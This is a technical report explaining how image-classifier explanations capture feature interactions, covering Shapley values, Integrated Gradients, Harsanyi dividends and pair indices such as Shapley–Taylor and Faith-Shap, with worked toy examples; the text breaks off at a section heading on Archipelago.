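# Feature interactions in image classifiers: Harsanyi dividends, Hessians and interaction-aware saliency maps

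## What does a pixel-by-pixel saliency map leave out?

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "ladybug" or "hummingbird". A saliency map explains one of those scores with a second picture of the same size, in which the brightness of each pixel shows how much the matching pixel in the original mattered to the score. A doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis.

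Classifiers often respond to combinations of pixels, but a map with one number per pixel can't show the joint effect of several pixels. Researchers call this effect a feature interaction, and they have used ideas from cooperative game theory, statistics and calculus to define and measure it.

An image classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the class saliency map, which shows the size of the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel's value, using the largest of the three colour channels. The paper used the logit because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

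### Features, baselines and masking

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change. A cruder experiment is to cover part of the picture and see how the output changes, as Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. Most work on interactions builds on covering parts of the picture.

A feature is one unit of the input to which an explanation gives credit. It may be a single pixel value, a square patch, or a superpixel, which is a connected region of similar pixels. Explanations use superpixels mostly to save computing time. Images have so many pixels that searching for interacting ones is very slow, as *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) points out.

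Removing a feature from an image means replacing its values with those from a reference image, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that blaming a cause always involves comparing it with its absence, and they suggest a black image as the natural baseline. Others use an average image or a blurred copy of the original; *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), for example, blurs everything outside the chosen superpixels. A coalition S is a set of features that keep their original values while the rest take baseline values. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output for the resulting image.

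v(S) need not grow as S grows. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a small set of pixels is enough for the label "ladybug", but adding 20 more pixels from the same photograph changes the label to "adolescent newt (eft)". Another problem is that v(S) is computed on masked images, which may be unlike those the classifier was trained on. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, concede that virtually every masked image in their experiments lies outside the distribution of the training data. They take the classifiers' mostly sensible answers as a sign that the models can handle such images. Sundararajan and colleagues were more worried, and speculated that such images could produce artefacts in the scores.

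### Two ways to score single features

An attribution is a score for how much a feature, or a set of features, contributed to an output. Many methods score only individual features, and this report calls them marginal-effect methods. Two of them, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients (IG), recur throughout the literature on interactions.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. With d features, the score of feature i is

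Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that lack i. In words: put the features back one at a time in random order, and average the change in output at the moment feature i goes in.

IG works with derivatives instead of on-off masking. For a classifier output F, an input x and a baseline x′,

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt.

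The attribution for feature i is the output's average sensitivity to that feature as the whole image fades in from the baseline along a straight line, multiplied by the feature's total change from its baseline value.

Both sets of scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, but they take very different amounts of computation. An exact Shapley calculation needs the output for all 2^d coalitions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) calls this generally infeasible above 20 features. Sundararajan and colleagues estimated in 2017 that IG needs between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

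### Two models with the same map

Take two models with two features each:

- f = 4·x₁·x₂
- g = 2·x₁ + 2·x₂

Let the input be (1,1) and the baseline (0,0). Both models output 4 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so in each case there is a total of 4 to divide between the two pixels.

For f, the Shapley value of x₁ is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding x₁ first leaves the output at 0, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 4, so x₁ gets 2. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 2. Under IG, both features equal t along the path, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is 4·x₂ = 4t, and its integral from 0 to 1 is also 2. For g, each feature adds 2 regardless of the other's value. Both methods therefore give both models the scores (2, 2), and the two saliency maps are identical.

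Masking one feature lowers the output of g from 4 to 2, as a score of 2 would suggest, but masking one feature in f lowers the output to 0. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) notes that this kind of interaction cannot be detected from the attributions alone.

Agricultural statisticians faced the same problem. According to Tsang and colleagues, many of them thought it best to investigate one question at a time, until Ronald Fisher insisted in the 1920s that only experiments with combinations of treatments could reveal interactions. For image classifiers, the equivalent is to examine v(S) for several coalitions as well as the final scores.

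### What counts as an interaction

The usual definition is a failure of additivity. A function has an interaction among a set of features if nobody can write it as a sum of functions, one for each feature in the set, each of which leaves that feature out. For two features this means that no choice of a and b gives f(x₁, x₂) = a(x₁) + b(x₂). There is a quick test. For any additive function, the sum

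F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

is zero. For g it is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. For f it is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, so f has an interaction. This alternating sum is the two-feature case of the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a coalition's value that its smaller coalitions do not account for. Calculus offers a parallel test through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose entry for x₁ and x₂ is 4 in f and 0 in g.

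A main effect is the effect of one feature on its own, and all other effects are interaction effects. The model g has only main effects, while f has only an interaction effect relative to the baseline (0,0). Most models, like 3·x₁ + x₂ + 5·x₁·x₂, have both. A term such as x₁² is nonlinear but involves only one feature, so it is a main effect.

The order of an interaction is the number of features involved. The function x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃ + x₁·x₃ has three interactions of order two and none of order three, because each term leaves out one of the three features. The product x₁·x₂·x₃ has one interaction of order three.

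Interaction differs from correlation, though people easily confuse the two. Butler and colleagues stress that "interaction" describes how the model uses its inputs, not whether those inputs tend to occur together. Two neighbouring pixels of sky may nearly always match in colour and still have purely additive effects on a logit.

Whether an interaction shows up also depends on the choice of output and baseline. Suppose g is a logit in a two-class problem and a logistic function converts it to a probability. The probability is 0.50 with both features masked, 0.88 with either one present and 0.98 with both. The alternating sum is now about −0.28, although g is additive. For the product x₁·x₂ at (1,1), Sarpong and Commey show that switching the baseline from (0,0) to (1,0) changes the IG scores from (½, ½) to (0, 1). The same switch gives f the scores (0, 4) and makes the alternating sum between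 the baseline and the input zero. The function still contains the interaction, but x₁ now has the same value in the baseline and the input, so comparing them cannot reveal it. With a black baseline, this happens to every pixel that is already black in the image.

### Divided up, not ignored

Shapley values and IG both gave out all 4 points in f, which come entirely from the interaction, but their scores don't show that the two features produced those points together. Papers that propose interaction methods tend to describe the older ones more harshly. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) says that methods which score individual features "ignore feature interactions", which is too strong for these two methods. The 2021 survey by Tsang, Enouen and Liu overstates the problem in a similar way, and it names both Shapley values and IG.

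Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, proved a general version of this. They expand a network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms into those that involve one feature and those that involve several. The scores from all fourteen methods, Shapley and IG among them, turn out to be weighted sums of these terms. (Networks with the common ReLU unit have kinks and no Taylor series, so for them the argument applies to a smoothed version.)

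Their toy example is a model that recognises a study room by 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is 1 if present and 0 if not. With all three present, the model outputs 5. The Shapley value gives the book its own 3 points and a third of the joint 2, which makes 3⅔. A method that masks one object at a time gives the book 3 + 2 = 5, the desk 2 and the lamp 2, for a total of 9. The total exceeds the output because masking counts the joint effect three times, once for each object, rather than ignoring it.

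Shapley and IG do not always divide a joint effect in the same way. For x₁²·x₂ at (1,1) with a zero baseline, Shapley gives each feature ½, while IG gives x₁ two thirds and x₂ one third because of the square. The difference is larger for min(x₁, x₂) at (1,3), where IG gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, the feature that limits it, and Shapley splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this second example, call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The finished map does not show which part of a pixel's score came from dividing a joint effect.

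### Parts that need each other, and parts that replace each other

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two kinds of joint effect with a picture of a dog. Patches that show the nose, the tongue and a cheek together form a snout, which pushes the score towards "dog", and masking any one of the three removes the whole effect, as in f. The picture also has two spotty regions, and either one is enough for the classifier to detect a speckled coat, so the second is redundant once the first is there.

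A third small model, h = 4·x₁ + 4·x₂ − 4·x₁·x₂, captures redundancy. Its output is 4 whether one or both features are present. Shapley and IG again give (2, 2).

| Model | Neither present | One present | Both present | Shapley and IG scores | Loss from masking one | Alternating sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (both needed) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| g (additive) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
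| h (redundant) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2, 2 | 0 | −4 |

Redundancy seems to be common in trained classifiers. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7×7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence with everything else masked. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such set, even when two sets could share no more than one patch. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) reports many more for VGG19, an older convolutional network, with 6.93 sets per image and about seven patches in each. Seven separate sets would fill the whole grid, so many of them must overlap, which makes the 30% figure the safer guide to real alternatives.

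Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% rule. If the classifier had low confidence in its label for the full photograph, 90% of that is also low, and the patches may not even restore the label. Their own 2025 search, on 15 classifiers, requires the original label to rank first. It can still find several sufficient sets in one photograph, but they analysed only the highest-ranked set per image, so they don't give a new estimate of how often this happens. Their rule is looser than the 90% rule in one respect, since a set can pass with very low confidence.

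If two non-overlapping sets each restore 90% of the confidence, their effects cannot be additive, because together they would then restore 180% of it. But some of this non-additivity may come from the softmax, as it did when the additive g was converted to a probability. Results measured in confidence are therefore weaker evidence about interactions in the logit.

### Finding, scoring and drawing

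Work on interactions mixes three tasks: detecting which sets of features interact, assigning a number to each detected set, and drawing those numbers as a heat map. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a method that separates the first two. Its detection step uses an alternating sum like the one above, and would pick out the pair in f but not the pair in g. Its scoring step subtracts the output at the baseline from the output with only the chosen set present. This score includes the main effects of the set's members, so it is 4 for the pair in both f and g, and it can be read as an interaction only if the detection step was right.

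A heat map can hide an interaction even when the method has found it. Suppose a method correctly finds the pair in f and scores it 4. The map has only one value per pixel, so the method must either give both pixels the 4 or split it between them. Either way, the reader sees two bright spots, just as for g. H-Sets finds sets using second derivatives, scores each one, and adds the results into a single map, whereas separate maps would keep the grouping visible. It also uses segmentation software to keep each set within one region of the image, so a tidy outline in the final map may come as much from the segmentation as from any interaction in the classifier.

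## What is a Harsanyi dividend?

The alternating sum that separated f from g works for two features, and the Harsanyi dividend extends it to a set of any size. The dividend comes from economics, where the question was how to divide money among people who earn more together than apart.

Lloyd Shapley answered that question in 1953 with the Shapley value. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, traces the dividend to a 1959 paper by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi assigned every coalition a dividend, positive or negative, for its members to share. A player's payoff is the sum of that player's shares, and if the members always share equally, the payoffs are the Shapley values.

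Harsanyi returned to bargaining in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). The solution associated with these papers also covers bargains in which players can't transfer payoff to one another. Hart (1994) explains in *The Harsanyi Value* that the solution uses weights to put the players' utilities on a common scale, and that every member of a coalition then receives the same weighted dividend. Image classifiers don't need this weighting, because the players are features and the payoff is a logit, a single number that can be divided among them.

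### From outputs to dividends

The definition starts from the empty coalition, whose dividend d(∅) is v(∅), the classifier's output for the baseline image. For any other set T, take v(T) and subtract the dividends of all the smaller sets inside T. What remains is d(T). For one feature this gives v(a) − v(∅), and for two it gives v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), the alternating sum from before. Continuing the substitution produces a formula that uses only the outputs:

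d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S), summed over all S ⊆ T.

The sign is plus if S leaves out an even number of T's features and minus if it leaves out an odd number.

Suppose a photograph has three patches: a hummingbird's beak (a), its wing (b) and a flower (c). The table lists an invented "hummingbird" logit for each way of masking them.

| Patches present | Output v | Calculation | Dividend d |
|---|---|---|---|
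| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 | 3 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 6 − 5 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 |

As Mehrotra and colleagues point out, v alone does not separate individual effects from joint ones. The beak and wing together score 5, of which 2 points come from their individual dividends and 3 from the dividend for the pair. The flower adds nothing alone or with only one of the other patches, but it adds 1 point when both are present. The dividends sum to 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6, the output for the whole photograph.

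The last row of the table follows the inclusion–exclusion counting rule. It starts with v(abc) and subtracts the outputs for the three pairs. Each patch belongs to two pairs, so this subtracts its own effect twice, and adding the three single-patch outputs puts one copy back. The baseline output has then been counted 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 time, and a final subtraction removes it. Mathematicians call the step from v to d a Möbius transform.

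### Getting the outputs back

The transform loses nothing. Adding up the dividends of all the sets inside T, including T itself, recovers the output:

v(T) = Σ d(S), summed over all S ⊆ T.

To check this from the explicit formula, replace each d(S) by its own sum of outputs, and collect the terms that contain v(L) for some particular L inside T. If T has k more features than L, there are C(k, m) sets between them that have exactly m features more than L, and each contributes v(L) with the sign (−1)^m. The total coefficient of v(L) is

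C(k, 0) − C(k, 1) + C(k, 2) − … = (1 − 1)^k,

which is 0 unless k = 0. Only v(T) survives.

No other set of numbers has this property. The equation for the empty set fixes d(∅), the equation for each single feature then has one unknown left, and so on up to the full set. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves uniqueness this way, by induction on the size of the set. Dehez gives an older argument that goes back to Shapley. A unanimity game has value 1 if all members of a chosen set are present and 0 otherwise. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way, and the weights are the dividends.

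In terms of algebra, the dividends are the coefficients of a polynomial. If a, b and c equal 1 when a patch is present and 0 when it is masked, the hummingbird game is

v = a + b + 3ab + abc.

Ren and colleagues used x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆ as one of their test functions, also with on-off inputs. Its dividends are 1 for each of the three groups of inputs in the formula and 0 for the other 61 subsets.

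A trained network doesn't come with such a formula, so in the same 2021 paper, researchers trained two small networks to imitate functions with known interactions. For each input, they took as many of the strongest dividends as there were true interactions and compared the two lists. The overlap (the number of sets on both lists divided by the number on either) averaged 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other. This is decent evidence that dividends can recover a structure the network has learned, though only for small artificial problems.

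### Shapley values as shared dividends

Harsanyi's result about equal sharing gives a second formula for the Shapley value:

Shapley(i) = Σ d(T) / |T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

In the hummingbird game, the beak gets its own 1 point, half of the 3 points it makes with the wing, and a third of the 1 point that needs all three patches. That is 1 + 3/2 + 1/3 = 17/6. The wing also gets 17/6, the flower gets 1/3, and the total is 6.

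This agrees with the average over random orders because, as the patches are put back one by one, each dividend is added when the last patch in its set goes in. The 3 points for beak and wing are added with the later of the two, and each is equally likely to be the later one. In general, d(T) is added with the last member of T, and each member comes last in a fraction 1/|T| of the orders. Over the six orders, the beak adds 1, 1, 4, 1, 5 and 5 points, which total 17 and average 17/6, confirming the figure.

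The formula also shows that models with different dividends can have the same Shapley values. The models f, g and h all had the scores (2, 2), but their dividends for the first feature, the second feature and the pair are (0, 0, 4), (2, 2, 0) and (4, 4, −4), respectively.

Dividends don't have to be shared equally. Dehez reviews weighted Shapley values, which divide each dividend in proportion to weights assigned to the players. When a dividend is negative, a larger weight can lower a player's score. In h, suppose x₁ has weight 3 and x₂ has weight 1. The feature x₁ keeps its own 4 points but bears three quarters of the −4, so it ends up with 1 point and x₂ with 3.

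### Cooperation and redundancy

A positive dividend usually means that the features have their effect only together, as the beak and wing do, so researchers call this an AND interaction. A negative dividend usually means that the features are redundant. In h, either feature is enough alone, and the pair's −4 corrects for counting both.

These readings need care because conflict also produces negative dividends. If two patches score 2 each but only 1 together, the pair's dividend is −3, which is more negative than redundancy alone can explain. The signs reverse for evidence against a class. If two patches each lower the logit by 2, and together lower it by no more than 2, their joint dividend is +2. The sign also alternates with the number of redundant features. If a dog's coat has three spotty regions, and any one of them is enough to raise the "dog" logit by the full 2 points, each region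 has a dividend of 2 and each pair has −2. The trio has a dividend of +2, even though the regions don't cooperate.

It takes seven dividends to describe this simple "any one will do" rule. An OR interaction does it with one number. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, give the example of a film review containing the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to signal a negative opinion. If N is the set of all features, the formula for a non-empty set T is

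I_or(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(N without S), summed over all S ⊆ T.

The ordinary dividend starts with everything masked and adds features, while this formula starts with the full image and masks them. The effect I_or(T) is present whenever at least one feature in T is present. For the three spotty regions, the set of all three has an OR interaction of 2, and every other set has 0.

OR interactions are awkward for describing features that have an effect only in combination. The hummingbird game has four non-zero dividends but seven non-zero OR interactions: 5, 5 and 1 for the single patches, −4, −1 and −1 for the pairs, and 1 for the trio. Sharing each one equally among its members still gives the right Shapley values.

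Describing real images probably requires both AND and OR interactions. Suppose a dog's nose, tongue and cheek add 3 points to the output only when all three are present, and two spotty regions add 2 points when either or both are present. Ordinary dividends need four non-zero terms to describe this (3, 2, 2 and −2), while a mixed description needs only an AND interaction of 3 and an OR interaction of 2. Zheng and colleagues describe a method by Li and Zhang that splits every output v(S) into two parts, explains one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions, and adjusts the split to minimize the sum of the interactions' absolute values.

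The mixed description also reproduces every v(S) exactly, but it is no longer unique, because each way of splitting the outputs gives another exact description. The method chooses among them by favoring small totals, so any OR interaction it reports reflects both the classifier and this selection rule.

### The axioms

Ren and colleagues prove that the dividend satisfies seven axioms from game theory. Four of them come up constantly:

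- Efficiency: all the dividends add up to v(N), the output for the full image. Leaving out the empty set, they add up to v(N) − v(∅), the same total that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide.
- Linearity: if an output is the sum of two others, its dividends are the sums of theirs. Averaging the logits of two networks therefore averages their dividends.
- Dummy: if a feature changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present, every larger set that contains it has a dividend of 0.
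- Symmetry: if two features have the same effect on every coalition that lacks both, exchanging one for the other in a set leaves the dividend unchanged. In the hummingbird game, the beak and wing are symmetric, so each must have the same dividend with the flower.

The recursive axiom, another of the seven, helps in interpreting interactions of order three and above. It states that d(abc) equals the joint effect of a and b when c is present minus their joint effect when c is masked. The alternating sum for beak and wing is 6 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 4 with the flower visible and 3 with it masked, so the three-way dividend is 4 − 3 = 1. How strongly beak and wing interact therefore depends on what else is visible, and their dividend of 3 measures the interaction when the rest of the photograph is masked.

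*INTER* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites the four main axioms as a reason to trust the dividend. The paper studies models that answer questions about pictures, with the image and the text prompt as the only two players and the logit of each generated token (a word or part of a word) as the payoff. Over four models and two benchmarks, the average absolute size of the image–text dividend ranged from 0.06 to 2.10. The paper concludes from these positive averages that the models make some use of interactions between image and text. This is a weak test because an average of absolute values is zero only if every value is zero, so almost any network would pass.

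The axioms follow from the dividend's formula, so they would hold even if v were a table of random numbers. They don't single out the dividend, since some other interaction scores satisfy versions of the same four. The dividend is unique because its values must reproduce the output for every coalition.

### Exact, but for one game only

Ren and colleagues call this exact reproduction "faithfulness", and in 2021 they compared the faithfulness of dividends with that of other methods. For one network trained on data about television news, they measured the average squared difference between the network's outputs on masked inputs and the outputs that each explanation implied. It was 130.8 for Shapley values and about 0.00000000001 for dividends. Dividends were certain to do better, because there is one for each of the 2^n coalitions of n features, which is enough to fit any v perfectly, while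 Shapley values give only one number per feature.

The dividends reproduce the classifier's output for one image under one way of masking. They don't determine its output for a different photograph, or for the same photograph with a patch only half darkened.

A change of baseline can hide an interaction, as it did for f = 4·x₁·x₂, or turn part of it into main effects. If the input of f stays at (1, 1) but the baseline changes from black to mid-grey, (½, ½), the output is 1 with both features masked, 2 with only one present and 4 with both. The empty set, each single feature and the pair then all have a dividend of 1, so the interaction has shrunk from 4 to 1 and each feature has gained a main effect. For this function, the pair's dividend is always 4·(x₁ − r₁)·(x₂ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the baseline values.

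Zheng and colleagues consider the choice of baseline a core unsolved problem of game-theoretic explanation. Ren and colleagues proposed learning the baseline, starting from each feature's average over the data and allowing small adjustments that make the dividends smaller in total. The dividends reproduce the outputs under any baseline, so these adjustments can't make them less exact. But a baseline chosen to give a short explanation may make a classifier look simpler than a black or blurred baseline would, so the short explanation is poor evidence that the classifier is simple. Other ways of masking, such as filling a hole with colours from its surroundings, also change v and the dividends.

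The choice of output can change which dividends are largest. If the hummingbird scores are logits in a two-class problem, a logistic function turns 0, 1, 5 and 6 into probabilities of 0.500, 0.731, 0.993 and 0.998. Measured in probability, the beak and the wing each have a dividend of 0.23, their pair has 0.03 and the trio has 0.004. The pair has the largest dividend in logits but a very small one in probability, because the probability has little room left to rise.

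For classifiers, Ren et al. and Zheng et al. both use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, this undoes the logistic function. With more than two, the log-odds equal the correct class's logit minus a nonlinear combination of all the other logits, so an interaction in the log-odds may come from how the classifier scores other classes.

Results also depend on how the input is divided into features. If the beak and wing form a single patch, that patch has a dividend of 5, which includes the interaction of 3 between them, and an interaction of 1 with the flower. The Shapley values change too. The merged patch gets 5½, whereas the beak and wing had a total of 5⅔, and the flower's score rises from ⅓ to ½. Zheng and colleagues call this a conflict of attributions and note that there is no generally accepted way to partition an input.

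### The cost of computing them

Computing all the dividends, like computing exact Shapley values, requires the classifier's output for every coalition. A 7×7 grid of patches has about 560 trillion coalitions, and evaluating them all at a thousand images a second would take about 18,000 years. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is far from efficient.

Analysing only a few features keeps the number of coalitions manageable. In *Disentangling Primitive Representation Structures for Image Generation*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied OR interactions to image-generation networks. They divided each image into a 6×6 grid but analysed only nine patches, picked at random from the main object, which reduced the number of coalitions from about 69 billion to 512.

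Dividends of large sets also magnify errors in the model's outputs. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. If each output has a small independent error, for instance because the masking fills the removed regions with random noise, the typical error in the dividend is 2^(k/2) times as large, which is a factor of 32 at order ten.

Dividends of small sets require far fewer outputs. The dividend of a pair requires only four, however many features the image has. For the 49 patches of the 7×7 grid, 1,226 outputs are enough to calculate every dividend of order one and two.

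## How do other interaction scores share out the dividends?

A complete list of dividends is exact, but ten features have 1,023 of them. Most explanations stop at pairs, so they either drop the dividends of larger sets or divide them among smaller ones. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in its set. Scores for pairs extend this idea using different division rules.

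In the hummingbird game, the beak (a) and the wing (b) each have a dividend of 1, their pair has 3, and the trio with the flower (c) has 1. Most of the pair scores below add some part of the trio's 1 to the pair's 3. Archipelago's score adds the main effects instead.

### The Shapley interaction index

The joint effect of beak and wing is 3 with the flower masked and 4 with it visible. Write Δ_S(C) for the alternating sum over the features in S when the features in C are also present. For a pair,

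Δ_ab(C) = v(C ∪ ab) − v(C ∪ a) − v(C ∪ b) + v(C).

The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens defined for sets of any size in 1999, is a weighted average of these effects. With n features,

SII(S) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S(C),

where the sum runs over all C that share no feature with S. For beak and wing, C is either empty or the flower, each with weight ½, so the index is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The dividends give the same answer:

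SII(S) = Σ d(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all T ⊇ S.

The pair keeps its own 3 points and gets half of the trio's 1 point.

For single features, the index equals the Shapley value. A recursive axiom fixes the scores of larger sets and, together with linearity, symmetry and dummy, makes the index unique. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) states the axiom for pairs. A pair's score is the Shapley value of the two features merged into one, minus the Shapley value that each would have if the other were absent. Here that is 5½ − 1 − 1 = 3½.

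The index counts parts of the output more than once. The trio's 1 point adds ½ to each of the three pairs, for a total of 1½, even though the Shapley values already account for all 6 points of the output. For a product of n features with output 1, the pair scores alone add up to n/2.

A correction restores the total by subtracting, at order two, half of each pair score from the Shapley value of each member. This leaves the beak and wing with 5/6 each and the flower with −1/6. Fumagalli and colleagues apply this version to a model of Californian house prices. For one house in San Francisco, latitude and longitude each raise the price according to their Shapley values. Once pairs are also scored, latitude's own contribution nearly vanishes and is replaced by that of the pair.

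### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, require the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅) from the start. The user chooses a maximum order k. Every set smaller than k keeps its own dividend and gets nothing else. Sets of exactly k features share the larger dividends equally:

ST(S) = Σ d(T) / C(|T|, k), summed over all T ⊇ S, if |S| = k.

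For k = 2, the trio's 1 point goes to three pairs, so beak and wing get 3 + 1/3 = 10/3. The original formula,

ST(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ_S(C) / C(n − 1, |C|),

agrees, since (2/3)·(3 + 4/2) = 10/3. Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues (2021), in *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning*, describe this division as projecting the dividends onto smaller sets. They use the pair scores to show which part of one image matches which part of another.

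The index satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency, but these four axioms do not determine a unique score for pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues add an interaction distribution axiom: if a function is a pure interaction among the features in T, a smaller set inside T gets no share unless it has k features, the maximum order. This makes the index unique, because every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and in each of those the new axiom and dummy allow only T itself to receive a share if T has fewer than k features, and only its subsets of size k otherwise. Efficiency and symmetry then force equal shares.

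### Faith-Shap

Shapley values also have a property that has nothing to do with dividing payoffs. Of all ways to give one score to each feature, they produce the sums that best match v, by a particular weighted measure of squared error. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend this property to pairs and larger sets. They choose scores E(T), for sets of at most ℓ features, that minimize

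Σ μ(S) · [ v(S) − Σ E(T) ]²,

where the inner sum covers every scored set inside S. The scores must reproduce the outputs for the baseline and the full image exactly. For the other coalitions, the weight is

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

which is largest when nearly everything is masked or nearly everything is visible.

With three patches, all six of these coalitions have the same weight. For ℓ = 2, the description has no three-way term, so its three-way alternating sum is zero. Its outputs for the three pairs, minus its outputs for the three single patches, must therefore equal 6, the output for the full image. The actual outputs give 7 − 2 = 5. To make up the difference of 1 with the smallest squared error, each pair's output goes up by 1/6 and each single patch's output goes down by 1/6. The single patches end up at 5/6, 5/6 and −1/6, which are their scores. The output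 for beak and wing rises to 31/6, so their pair score is 31/6 − 5/6 − 5/6 = 3.5.

The total squared error is 1/6. It is 1/3 for the Shapley–Taylor scores and 16⅔ for Shapley values without any pair scores.

Faith-Shap with ℓ = 2 gives each pair inside a larger set T a share of 6 / [ |T|(|T| + 1) ] of T's dividend, and each single feature a share of −2(|T| − 2) / [ |T|(|T| + 1) ]. The shares add up to 1, but those of single features are negative. This is why the flower scores −1/6. Someone could easily misread that score as evidence against "hummingbird", but adding the flower never lowers the logit.

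Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this best-fit type that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. The result depends on allowing infinite weight only for the empty and full coalitions. Hamilton and colleagues had already found weights, including infinite weight on single features, that produce the second-order Shapley–Taylor index. That index therefore matches the model's outputs for single features exactly, and all its error falls on larger coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues later proved that the Shapley interaction index for pairs also solves a weighted least-squares problem. A good fit is therefore a weaker argument for Faith-Shap than it first appears, because the choice of weights decides which masked images the scores should match best.

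### Why some pair scores agree

Keep beak and wing aside, and let every other feature be present with probability t. The expected joint effect of the pair is then 3 + t, because the trio's dividend counts only when the flower is present. All three indices average this quantity over t from 0 to 1:

- The Shapley interaction index gives every t equal weight.
- Faith-Shap uses the weight 6t(1 − t), which favours half-masked images.
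- Shapley–Taylor uses 2(1 − t), which favours images that are mostly masked.

The average of t is 1/2 for the first two scores and 1/3 for Shapley–Taylor, so their values are 3.5, 3.5 and 10/3. The first two no longer agree when a fourth patch is added, because a four-way dividend contributes in proportion to t², whose average is 1/3 with equal weights but 3/10 under Faith-Shap.

The single-feature scores differ even with three patches. The Shapley interaction index gives the beak its full Shapley value of 17/6, which already includes half of the pair's 3 points. Faith-Shap counts those points only once, in the pair score, and gives the beak 5/6.

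These choices can reverse an explanation. Take a majority vote among three features, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. Any two features have a joint effect of +1 when the third is masked and −1 when it is present. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0, so the function seems to consist entirely of interactions. Faith-Shap gives each single feature 1/3 and each pair 0, as if the function were additive. Both indices satisfy the same four axioms, and their scores add up to 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction index for giving each pair 0 on this function, and the same objection applies to Faith-Shap.

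In Tsai and colleagues' own counterexample, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the output, but each pair reduces it by 0.1 through poor cooperation. Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the real loss, while Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1. Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small coalitions, so the jump in output when a second person joins dominates its score.

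In a test on short film reviews that Tsai and colleagues reported in 2022, Faith-Shap also reached a set accuracy with fewer model evaluations (887) than Shapley–Taylor (2,781) or the Shapley interaction index (3,960). But they estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two by sampling random orders, so the gap may reflect the estimators more than the scores. Hamilton and colleagues had reported in 2021 that regression made estimating Shapley–Taylor roughly ten times more efficient. In 2024, Fumagalli and colleagues used regression to estimate the Shapley interaction index, and their tests included an image classifier with 14 superpixels.

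### Archipelago's set score

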